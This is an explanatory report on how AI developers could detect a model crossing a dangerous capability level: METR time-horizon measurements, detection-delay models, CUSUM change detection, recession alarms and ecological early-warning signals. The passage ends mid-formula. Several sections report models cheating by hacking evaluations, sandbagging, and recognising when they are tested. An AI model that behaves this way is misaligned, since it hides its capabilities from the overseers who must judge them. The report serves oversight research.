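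Near the ceiling, the estimate depends on details that have little to do with hard tasks. METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. Although this only improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original results included a few failures on very easy tasks, which the curve could fit only by sloping gently. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

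A handful of tasks can change a model's measured horizon just as much. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over seven. Most of the difference came from a small group of AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%.

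Anthropic reported the same problem with its own task tests in August 2026, six months after it had trouble ruling out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the entry-level threshold.

Saturation also makes forecasts harder to check. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too cautious, because Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours or so. But the interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model's horizon might have been barely longer than its predecessor's, or it might already have passed the year-end forecast.

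### Longer tasks and tasks without an answer key

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing two experts on each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours of skilled work. Estimating the times takes less work but is less accurate. When METR compared earlier estimates with measured times, it found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A fourfold error equals two doublings of task length, or six months of progress.

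METR changed its tests in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks extend the top of the scale. In a secondhand news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about one working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. On that trend, models would reach a two-month project in about eleven months.

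The open-ended tasks test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Because models still fail such tasks, the tasks can again help rule out a capability. But people have to score the results, which is slow, and researchers may disagree about what is useful. The failures are evidence that models can't fully automate AI research only to the extent that the research depends on this kind of judgement.

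High scores on the older kind of task are limited evidence of how well agents do real work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents complete software projects worth days or weeks of human work when progress is easy to check, but do significantly worse when they need strategic judgement. In some runs that looked successful, the agent had cheated by hacking the evaluation. METR now has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a horizon, which adds to the delay.

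In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

Naam (2026) estimated the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by using capability-index scores to extrapolate METR's horizons to newer models, then comparing the results with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so an alarm based on the extrapolated horizon could sound 15 months before the same ability appeared in real work. The comparison is rough because the companies'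 tasks differ in kind from METR's and some of the horizons are projections.

An error that large is serious in a forecast of when AI will automate research. It matters less in a warning system, because an alarm that comes too early still leaves time to prepare. But a developer that imposed costly safeguards 15 months too soon would probably take the next alarm less seriously.

### What happens when tests fall behind

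Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of late detection in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place every dangerous capability on a single scale from 0 to 10, and an AI model's true position on it is hidden. Each test checks for danger at one point on the scale, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest point at which any test has found it. They assume that tests can miss a danger but never give a false positive, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true position.

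Detection depends on how sensitive the tests are at each point on the capability scale. If sensitivity is a constant *k* and the model has climbed a distance *d* past the threshold, the chance that no test has yet revealed the crossing is *e*^(−*kd*). If the scale extends far enough past the threshold, the model climbs about 1/*k* beyond it on average before a test reveals the crossing, so doubling the sensitivity halves that distance.

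In the example below, the threshold is 5 and capability rises by one point per time step. The stronger tests are four times as sensitive as the weaker ones. These numbers are illustrative.

| Tests available | Crossings never detected | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tests over the whole scale | Almost none | 0.5 steps |
| Weaker tests over the whole scale | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
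| Strong tests up to 6, very weak ones above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weaker tests up to 6, very weak ones above | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

When the weaker tests stop working at 6, the average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because the average leaves out undetected crossings, and there are now four times as many of those. An evaluator who judged the tests by how quickly they had caught past crossings would draw the wrong conclusion. If the threshold lies beyond the point where good testing stops, the tests miss more than 80% of crossings.

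In this model, only tests aimed at or above the threshold can reveal a crossing. Easier tests only show an AI system approaching the threshold. A set of rule-out tests, all easier than the threshold, could therefore stop ruling out a crossing but could not show that one had happened.

Bova and colleagues also simulate a company that builds new tests quickly at first and then cuts back under competitive pressure. The estimate improves for a while because the early tests cover the levels that models are about to reach. Then models pass the highest levels the tests cover, and the estimate falls far behind just after the threshold. By then the tests have a good record, so people may trust them more than they should. People could also mistake the flattening scores for a slowdown in AI progress.

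Whether tests show a crossing also depends on how a company spends its testing budget. If it builds tests only for the danger level it thinks models have reached, each round starts from an underestimate and the errors add up. If it builds tests only for the threshold, it can't tell when models are getting close and may conclude that it has plenty of time. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the money between the two. They also point out that starting late costs more, because the company has to build the same tests in less time and with less idea of what danger level they should target.

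The model assumes that one scale can cover all dangers, that tests aimed above an AI system's true ability always fail, and that old results stay valid as systems improve. It also assumes there are no false alarms, but METR has found that systems can pass a test by cheating, without having the ability it is meant to measure. A single scale is also doubtful because systems perform unevenly across kinds of work. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing group, and concluded that the sensitivities would be hard to work out from them. Their model is a good argument for building hard tests early, but a company can't use it to work out how many months late its own tests would be.

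### Scores below a model's real ability

How reliably a test can rule out a capability depends on how hard testers try to elicit the model's best performance. To work as an agent, a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set and checks whether any attempts ran out of computing budget.

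The scaffold can change the result. When METR moved to new testing software in January 2026, the result for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 on the same tasks, while the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. These differences were small compared with the intervals, and they almost disappeared on the enlarged set of tasks for the three models METR checked.

A larger gap could come from tools that METR doesn't use. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online critique, objected that METR wasn't testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. It argued that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from this software and not from the models. METR's current description of its method lists both products among the scaffolds it chooses from, which answers the objection for current tools but not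 for future ones. A model could cross a level months after its last test, without further training, because its users have found a better way to run it.

Developers can allow for this by widening the safety margin. If they expect better tools to double a model's horizon while it is in use, they should set the alarm one doubling lower, so that it goes off about three months earlier. But nobody knows the right margin in advance, and a wide one produces more false alarms.

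A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which evaluators call sandbagging. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test how a model behaves rather than what it can do, and a model that recognises a test may still try its best. But the more often models recognise tests, the weaker a failed test is as evidence that a model lacks the capability.

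Evaluators respond by looking for evidence beyond the score. When METR (2025) tested GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. The system found many cases of cheating, but its review also helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

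Evaluators can rely on reading a model's reasoning only if the model has to write it out. In its review of the first half of 2026, METR found that the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. A model that could do hard tasks without it would be better able to hide its capabilities, and evaluators would have less to check.

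## How quickly can a statistical alarm detect a gradual change?

When a test saturates, a developer can still track a series of measurements over time and watch for a change in how they behave. The theory behind this, called sequential or "quickest" change detection, grew out of factory quality control, where an inspector wants to stop a faulty machine quickly without shutting down the line over one odd part. The theory sets a limit on how quickly an alarm can detect a change for a given frequency of false alarms. With quarterly measurements and moderate noise, a sudden doubling in the pace of progress takes at least about a year to detect. A doubling that builds up over two years takes more than twice as long.

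### Adding up weak evidence

The oldest method, the Shewhart chart, compares each new observation with a fixed limit and ignores the earlier ones. It catches large faults at once but does badly with small, persistent ones, because ten slightly high readings in a row count for no more than one. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the evidence up instead. His method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), is the starting point of the survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. It keeps a running total,

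*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ),

and raises the alarm when *S* reaches a threshold. Here ℓₙ is the log-likelihood ratio of the latest observation, which is the natural logarithm of how probable that observation would be after the change divided by how probable it would be before. It is positive when the observation fits the changed process better and negative when it fits the old one better. The reset to zero stops a long quiet period from building up a large negative total that later evidence would first have to cancel.

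A hypothetical capability index has gained an average of 4 points a quarter and then starts to gain an average of 8. Quarterly gains vary randomly around the average with a standard deviation of 3 points. If this variation is normally distributed, ℓ = 4/9 × (gain − 6), so a gain above 6 points, halfway between the old and new averages, is evidence of a change. In the run below, the average gain doubles from the third quarter.

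| Quarter | Gain in points | Evidence (ℓ) | Running total (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | +1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 7 | +0.44 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 10 | +1.78 | 3.56 |
| 6 | 8 | +0.89 | 4.44 |

If the developer can accept one false alarm every 40 quarters, or ten years, it can set the threshold at the natural logarithm of 40, which is 3.69. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) proves that a threshold chosen this way keeps false alarms at least 40 quarters apart on average. With this threshold, the alarm sounds in quarter 6, the fourth quarter at the new pace.

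### The price of fewer false alarms

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of its standard deviation at observation 500, a shift too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the shift sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

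The average delay is roughly

log(average time to a false alarm) / (information per observation).

The information is the average amount that one observation after the change adds to the running total. For a jump of size *d* in a series with noise σ, it equals *d*² / (2σ²). In the example, it is 16/18, or about 0.89. Dividing 3.69 by this gives a delay of 4.2 quarters. The table shows the same jump at other noise levels.

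| Noise | Delay at one false alarm per 40 quarters | Delay at one per 400 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 1.0 quarters | 1.7 quarters |
| 3 points | 4.2 quarters | 6.7 quarters |
| 6 points | 16.6 quarters | 27 quarters |

Halving the noise cuts the delay by 75%. Lowering the alarm threshold enough to halve the delay, without better data, would cause a false alarm about every six quarters. A developer that wants a faster alarm should therefore spend its money on more precise measurement first.

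A better statistical method would not speed up detection much. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging an alarm by its worst-case delay, over every possible date of the change and every possible run of earlier data. He showed that CUSUM's delay approaches the minimum as false alarms become rarer, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM achieves the minimum exactly. The worst case is the usual measure because, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) explains, no procedure has the shortest average delay for every possible date of the change.

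A second index, equally noisy but independent of the first, would double the information and halve the delay if the developer combined the two into one total. Giving each indicator its own alarm would lead to more false alarms. Ten alarms that each go off falsely once in 40 quarters will together produce about one false alarm a year.

The simple formula is only a rough guide when delays are this short. If the noise is normally distributed, a more exact approximation gives one false alarm about every 200 quarters and a delay of nearly five quarters at the 3.69 threshold. Lowering the threshold to about 2.1 would raise the false alarm rate to one every 40 quarters and shorten the delay to about three quarters. Because the simple formula is less accurate for short delays, Liang and colleagues give a refined version that subtracts a constant.

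### When the change builds up over two years

Now suppose the index's quarterly gain rises by half a point each quarter until, after eight quarters, it is 8 points instead of 4. Liang and colleagues show that in such cases the alarm comes roughly when the information collected since the start of the change reaches the same threshold, 3.69. In the *k*th quarter of the speed-up, the gain is *k*/2 points above its old value, which adds *k*²/72 to the total. The total is 0.42 after four quarters and 2.83 after eight. The ninth quarter, with the full gain of 8 points, brings it to 3.72, so the alarm comes after about nine quarters.

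That assumes the developer knows in advance what shape the acceleration will take. A CUSUM rule designed for a sudden jump to 8 counts any gain below 6 as evidence against a change. The gains in the first year of the acceleration are mostly below 6, so the alarm comes after about ten quarters. The problem is worse if the pace stops rising early. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) gives an example in which the running total drifts downward after a real change because the rule was designed for a different one, which makes the delay very long. In the index example, the rule would take about six years on average to detect a lasting rise from 4 points to 5.5, an increase of almost 40% in the pace of progress.

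Lorden addressed this by testing simultaneously for every change above some minimum size. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) describes how to do this by building on Page's method. The developer then only has to choose the smallest acceleration that should trigger an alarm.

The nine-quarter delay is counted from the start of the acceleration. If the critical level is a doubled pace, the crossing happens in the eighth quarter and the alarm is only one quarter late. But the alarm shows only that the pace is no longer 4 points. Distinguishing a pace of 8 from a pace of 7 would take about 66 quarters with the same noise and the same tolerance for false alarms. So a company that has promised to act when progress doubles will have to either act on evidence that progress is faster, without knowing that it is twice as fast, or wait many years.

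The longer delay for gradual changes also matters less than it seems to. When the alarm sounds, the index is about 17 points above its old trend after a sudden jump and about 22 points above it after a gradual change. So the alarm takes more than twice as long, but the excess progress is only about a third larger.

Liang and colleagues analyse changes that grow exponentially, as a self-reinforcing acceleration in AI progress would. Their example is the early phase of a new pandemic wave. Evidence of such a change arrives faster and faster, so demanding fewer false alarms adds little delay. If the excess over the old pace doubled every year, cutting false alarms tenfold would add about 1.4 quarters to the detection time, compared with 2.6 after a sudden jump to a steady new pace. But each of those quarters would also bring more progress than the last.

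### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula assumes that the observations are independent, that the developer knows how they behave before and after the change, and that false alarms are rare enough for many observations to accumulate before the alarm. None of these assumptions holds well for AI data.

Quarterly gains are not independent, for two reasons. First, if one quarter's index reading is too high by chance, that quarter's gain looks too large and the next one too small. These errors partly cancel, so the formula overstates the delay. Second, some errors persist, and these make the formula understate the delay. If several models in a row have trained on material that happens to suit the benchmarks, their scores will all be too high, and the running total will count the same error several times. Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 1998. In his version, the analyst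 compares each observation with what the earlier ones would have predicted, and the delay formula keeps its form. But this requires a model of how the errors are related, which is hard to estimate from a few years of quarterly data.

The estimate of the old pace is also uncertain. With three years of quarterly data and noise of 3 points, its standard error is almost 0.9 points. If the true pace were 5 points instead of 4, the average time between false alarms at the 3.69 threshold would fall from about 200 quarters to about 45. A developer with a short record might therefore underestimate its past pace and mistake steady progress for an acceleration.

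### Dating breaks afterwards and monitoring as data arrive

Economists have separate methods for detecting what they call structural breaks, and most are designed to find them after the fact. The Chow test, from 1960, fits one trend before a suspected date and another after it, then checks whether the two differ by more than chance would explain. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for unknown dates, which searches all the ways of dividing the series into segments and picks the one with the smallest total error. Each segment needs a minimum length, often 15% of the data, so in a record of 40 quarters the search can't find a break in the last six.

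These methods are good for determining when an acceleration began, but they make poor alarms, even if someone reruns them every quarter. A test with a 5% chance of a false positive has a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive in 20 independent tries. Successive tests on a growing record are not independent, but they also produce a false positive eventually.

In 1996, Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a way to monitor a regression as new data arrive. The analyst fits a trend to a period that was presumably stable, then adds up the deviations of later observations from that trend. The alarm sounds when the sum crosses a boundary. This boundary widens over time to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at, say, 5%, whereas a CUSUM rule is certain to raise one eventually.

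Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm slows detection, especially when the change comes late. *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013) gives a later version of the boundary, which in its simplest form doubles in width by the time monitoring has lasted as long as the stable period. Applied to the index, with 40 quarters of history and a 5% overall chance of a false alarm, it detects a sudden doubling after about 12 quarters if the change comes as soon as monitoring begins. If the change comes 40 quarters later, detection takes about 24 quarters. Fremdt (2013) shows mathematically in *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* that restarting the sum in Page's manner helps with late changes. For a critical capability level, a false alarm is tolerable but a three-year delay is not, so it makes more sense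 to limit how often false alarms occur than to limit the chance of ever having one.

### Recessions as a precedent

Nobody has tested any of these alarms on a crossing of an AI capability level. Recessions are the closest well-documented case. They often begin gradually, the indicators conflict, and a committee declares the date afterwards.

In the United States that committee belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) placed the last peak before the financial crisis in December 2007, almost a year earlier. *Official BCDC Announcements*, a list on committee member Jeffrey Frankel's website, gives the dates of other announcements.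 The lags between turning points and announcements run from eight to 20 months.

| Turning point | Announcement | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, March 2001 | November 26, 2001 | 8 months |
| Trough, November 2001 | July 17, 2003 | 20 months |
| Peak, December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 months |
| Trough, June 2009 | September 20, 2010 | 15 months |

The committee announced the start of the 2001 recession in the month that it later chose as the end.

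Its 2008 statement explains why this takes so long. The survey of employers showed employment peaking in December 2007, but the household survey put the peak in November. Industrial production peaked in January 2008 and sales in June. Gross domestic product was still rising in the second quarter of 2008, while the income-based estimate of the same quantity had peaked in the third quarter of 2007. The committee first decided the decline was large enough to count as a recession, and only then identified the month it began. A company judging whether AI has doubled its pace of progress would also have to decide whether the change was large enough and when it began, and it can't decide the first until enough of the change has happened.

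Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, wanted something faster. Her chapter *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* proposed that the government pay households automatically early in a recession, which required a mechanical trigger. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over the last three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low in the previous 12 months. Sahm chose a three-month average to smooth out random monthly variation, and a change instead of a fixed level because the normal unemployment rate shifts over the decades.

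Using the figures available to policymakers at the time, the Sahm rule would have signalled the six recessions between 1970 and 2018 within about three months of their start, on average. It would have signalled the 2008–9 recession in April 2008, four months after it began and more than seven months before the NBER announced it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) reports that the rule signalled all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. It also lists a false alarm in November 1976, which Sahm's count doesn't include, and signals in 1959 and 1969 that came before recessions began. The counts may differ because statisticians have since revised the unemployment figures.

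The rule went off again in August 2024, when the July figures put the three-month average 0.53 points above its recent low. Sahm immediately doubted the signal, saying that "this time really could be different" (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red, but the ‘Sahm Rule’ creator says*). Three days later she described the country as "uncomfortably close" to a recession, but thought it would be inappropriate for the central bank to act at once (Anstey, 2024, *The U.S. is ‘uncomfortably close’ to a recession, says Sahm Rule creator*).

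Other data gave reason to doubt the signal. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that employment and output were still growing and that layoffs remained low. About a third of the past year's rise in unemployment came from people entering or re-entering the labour force, which can happen in a healthy economy. No recession followed. In April 2025 Sahm told the economist Paul Krugman that the rule had "some blind spots" and that there was nothing magical about half a percentage point (Krugman, *An Interview With Claudia Sahm*, 2025). EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) reported that the indicator stood at zero in November 2026.

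The rule can miss a gradual rise. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year, the rule would never go off, even after five years and a total rise of two points, because the low it uses for comparison would rise too. An AI alarm that compared this year's progress with last year's would have the same weakness. In the example where the index speeds up over eight quarters, the pace never exceeds its value a year earlier by more than 2 points, so a rule requiring a 4-point rise within a year would miss a full doubling. The baseline should stay fixed at a period before AI made much difference to research, as in Anthropic's condition.

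Sahm has also worried about slow deterioration in the economy. In January 2026, she told Fortune (2026) that she was concerned when people took the lack of layoffs to mean there was no recession, even though hiring was very low.

Recessions are also easier to detect than crossings of AI capability levels. Unemployment figures come out every month, and Sahm could choose the threshold from past recessions, whereas an AI developer has no past crossings to calibrate with. Recessions tend to reinforce themselves too, because people who lose their jobs spend less, which causes further layoffs. Even in the mild recession of 2001, unemployment eventually rose by about two percentage points, so a half-point rise was a reliable sign that it would keep rising. It is uncertain whether a modest acceleration in AI research would reinforce itself in the same way.

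The most useful part of Sahm's proposal may be its advance preparation. Before any alarm, Congress would settle the size and targeting of payments, and officials would build the systems to deliver them. In one version, a signal would lead only to a vote on whether to start the payments. In 2008 the tax authorities had estimated that they would need 60 days just to program their computers once Congress had settled the details. An AI developer that prepared its safeguards in advance could likewise remove much of the delay after an alarm, even if the alarm was no faster.

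### How sure to be before acting

All of these methods leave someone to decide how strong the evidence must be. Suppose acting on a false alarm costs *F* and failing to act after a real crossing costs *M*. If the probability of a crossing is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should raise the alarm once the probability of a crossing reaches 1/21, or about 5%. A company treats the two mistakes as equally bad if it waits until a crossing is more likely than not.

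In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev developed a way to apply a probability threshold to a stream of data. The observer starts with a guess at how likely the change is to begin in any period, then after every observation updates the probability that it has already begun, and raises the alarm when that probability passes a set level. Xie and colleagues give the formula for the update. Suppose a doubling in the index example has a one-in-40 chance of starting each quarter. After a run of ordinary quarters, the probability that it has started settles near 2%, and a single gain of more than about 6.3 points lifts it past 5%. A real doubling would produce a gain that large in its first quarter about 70% of the time, but one this large would also occur by chance in roughly one ordinary quarter out of five.

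A 5% threshold therefore means about one false alarm a year. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a round of extra tests. If an alarm halts development, *F* is much larger and the threshold should be higher.

The formula also assumes that the developer has only one chance to decide. If the developer can wait a quarter for better evidence, the relevant harm from a miss is only what one quarter's delay would cause. If that is five times the harm from a false alarm instead of 20 times, the threshold rises to about 17%. The threshold also rises if the safeguards would prevent only part of the harm.

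In the debate over the 2024 recession signal, the policy group Employ America also argued for weighing risks. It said that people usually design recession rules to give no false positives, so some risk of recession remains even when a rule has not triggered. It concluded that a central bank that wants to prevent a recession should cut interest rates without waiting for the rule to trigger.

The threshold is hard to set because people disagree about how much worse a missed crossing would be than a false alarm, and there is no past crossing from which to estimate the harm. Someone who expects a miss to bring a few months of weak security might judge it twice as bad, which gives a threshold of 33%. Someone who fears the loss of human control might judge it 200 times as bad or far worse. At 200 the threshold is 0.5%, and a developer could hardly ever rule out a probability that high. A false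 alarm would also lose the developer time and revenue, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a miss. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm but the developer would suffer only a twentieth of the harm, its own interest is to wait until the probability of a crossing reaches 50%.

This is a good reason not to let a developer choose the ratio privately, but the calculation is still useful when people disagree about the ratio. Everyone who puts it between 5 and 100 should favour acting once the probability of a crossing exceeds 17%, and none should act below 1%. They can agree on cheaper steps when the probability is between those figures. If a month of extra testing costs a hundredth as much as a halt, it is worth doing at a far lower probability, provided it would reveal a real crossing in time for the company to respond.

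## Are there warning signs before a threshold is reached?

CUSUM and similar alarms can respond only to a change that has already begun. Some systems show signs of trouble earlier, while they still look normal, and ecologists and climate scientists have looked for these signs before fish stocks collapse or lakes turn green. The signs depend on the system having a stable state to lose, and a capability that simply grows doesn't have one. For AI, the more promising results come from small neural networks, where researchers have forecast the sudden appearance of a skill by monitoring the network's internal parts.

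### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

When a storm washes nutrients into a healthy lake, the water turns cloudy and then clears again. As pollution builds up over the years, the processes that clear the water grow weaker, and each recovery takes longer. At the tipping point, even a small disturbance can leave the lake murky for good. Researchers call the lengthening recovery "critical slowing down".

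It also shows up in a lake's ordinary fluctuations, so nobody has to disturb the lake on purpose. Let *x* be the system's distance from its stable state and *k* its recovery rate. Then

d*x*/d*t* = −*k x* + random shocks.

*Illusions of Criticality* (2024) describes this linear equation as a common approximation for systems near a stable point. Without new shocks, a fraction *e*^(−*ks*) of any deviation remains after time *s*. Because new shocks are unrelated to the system's current position, this fraction is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between readings taken *s* apart.

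Shocks add variance at a steady rate *q*, and recovery removes it at a rate of 2*k* times the current variance. The variance settles where the two rates are equal, at *q*/(2*k*). The table uses *q* = 1.

| Recovery rate (*k*) | Variance | Autocorrelation one time unit apart | Time to lose half a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.90 | 6.9 |

When *k* falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation goes from 0.37 to 0.90. Variance can also rise because the shocks have grown, but autocorrelation doesn't depend on their size, so both are worth checking.

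The variance becomes harder to measure as the tipping point gets closer. At *k* = 0.1, successive readings are so alike that 40 of them give only about as good an estimate of the variance as four independent readings would.

### The record in ecology

The clearest success in detecting warning signs comes from an experiment on yeast. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew yeast whose cells had to cooperate to digest sugar, so a population that became too sparse died out. Each day they moved a small fraction of every population into fresh food. Moving a smaller fraction had the same effect as a higher death rate, and above a certain rate every population collapsed.

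The team kept at least 46 populations at each of several death rates and recorded their fluctuations for five days. Closer to the tipping point, the standard deviation more than doubled, and fluctuations typically stayed correlated for more than a week, up from under two days. This agrees with the equation, in which recovery at least 3.5 times slower should raise the standard deviation by a factor of at least 1.9. After a one-day dose of salt, populations with low death rates recovered and those with higher death rates died out, confirming that the populations had become fragile.

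But Dai and colleagues compared many populations held at known distances from a tipping point. A forecaster has one system and doesn't know where its tipping point is, or whether it has one.

Experiments on whole lakes come closer to that situation. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and saw warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing. In a later experiment described by the University of Virginia, a team slowly fertilised a lake and stopped when the signals passed limits set in advance. Algae growth soon declined, while a lake that the team kept fertilising developed a large bloom more than two weeks after the warning. In both experiments, the researchers were pushing the lake toward a change they expected.

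The signals do much worse on records that don't come from experiments. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* identifies shallow lakes as the ecosystems where theory most supports these signals. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested them on plankton records from nine lakes, using the data processing that suited each method best. Of the series tested, 44 led up to a tipping point and 242 did not. The best method, which pooled several series, was right 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, and both uncertainty intervals included 50%. The classic method, which follows one series at a time, was right only 29% of the time on yearly data.

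One version of a machine-learning detector caught 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a tipping point, but it also raised an alarm on 80% of the others. Because 44 of the 286 series were heading for a tipping point, only about 17% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm on every series.

Some abrupt changes give no usable warning. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* examined a sudden change in plankton in 1988. In one species, variance rose two years before the change but stayed within its historical range, while in another it moved outside that range only after the change. Autocorrelation fell when it should have risen. O'Brien and colleagues list several kinds of abrupt change that involve no gradual loss of stability, such as a sudden shift in outside conditions or an unlucky run of shocks.

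Studying only past collapses can also make warning signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point, but in 266 runs the population collapsed by chance. Many of these runs first showed rising variance and autocorrelation, far more often than identical runs that survived. To collapse by chance, a population has to take many steps in the same direction, and those steps look like slowing recovery. A researcher who looks for signals only before famous collapses will therefore find them even where no tipping point was approaching, so a fair test must include systems that didn't collapse.

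According to *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), a warning signal can follow a clean trend for a long time without that trend leading to a tipping point. If one system's collapse triggers another's, there may also be a warning before the first collapse but none before the second.

### Does a growing capability have a stable state?

The equation assumes that something pulls the system back after a shock, but nothing does this to AI capability. When a developer finds a better training method, its next model keeps the gain. This means *k* is already zero. Variance therefore keeps growing and autocorrelation stays close to one, however far away the critical capability level is, so an alarm based on them would go off immediately.

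Subtracting the long-run trend doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining variation is mostly benchmark noise and uneven release timing. Both can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to a critical level.

The theory also requires the system to change at the threshold. In the lake, the clear state stops existing. But a time horizon of forty working days is a threshold that people chose, and a model just below it works much like a model just above it. So if a capability rises smoothly past such a threshold, slowing recovery has no clear meaning.

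Data on AI development would in any case be poorly suited to detecting these warning signs. The theory assumes shocks of roughly constant size, but AI companies keep changing how much they spend and how often they release models. O'Brien and colleagues got weak results even with between 97 and 342 monthly readings per lake, and a developer may have only a few new models a year.

These warning signals may apply to autonomous replication, where groups of copies die out if each copy produces fewer than one successor on average. They may also apply to AI research, if it has a tipping point. Some researchers have tried to model one.

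### Models that give AI a tipping point

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, assumes that an AI system has a safe state only while some control parameter α stays below a critical value. Above that value, the system jumps to a harmful state. The chance of an extreme loss is then almost the same as the chance that random fluctuations push α above the critical value. If that is right, developers could limit the risk of catastrophe by finding α and keeping it well below that value.

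This is a toy model without data, and Perrier leaves open what α is, which could be, for example, computing power or the strength of attacks on the system. The worked example also doesn't quite fit the argument. It uses the formula *V* = *x*³ − α*x*, where a stable state is a low point of *V*. *V* has no low point while α is negative and gains one when α rises above zero, so crossing the threshold creates a stable state instead of destroying one. The loss also starts near zero at the threshold and grows as α rises, so it would be extreme only if α were far above the threshold.

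To use a model of this kind, a developer would first need a measurable state that the system returns to, such as its usual rate of disobeying instructions. The developer could then run many copies, disturb each with a misleading prompt and measure how long it takes to behave normally again. Repeating this at several values of the suspected parameter, including some past the point where the system stops recovering, would be the AI version of the yeast experiment. The test would warn of a change in behaviour, but not of a rise in capability.

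A model closer to AI research automation comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI, while each further step also gets harder. Burtsev compares the two effects in one number,

*R* = χ*a*/σ,

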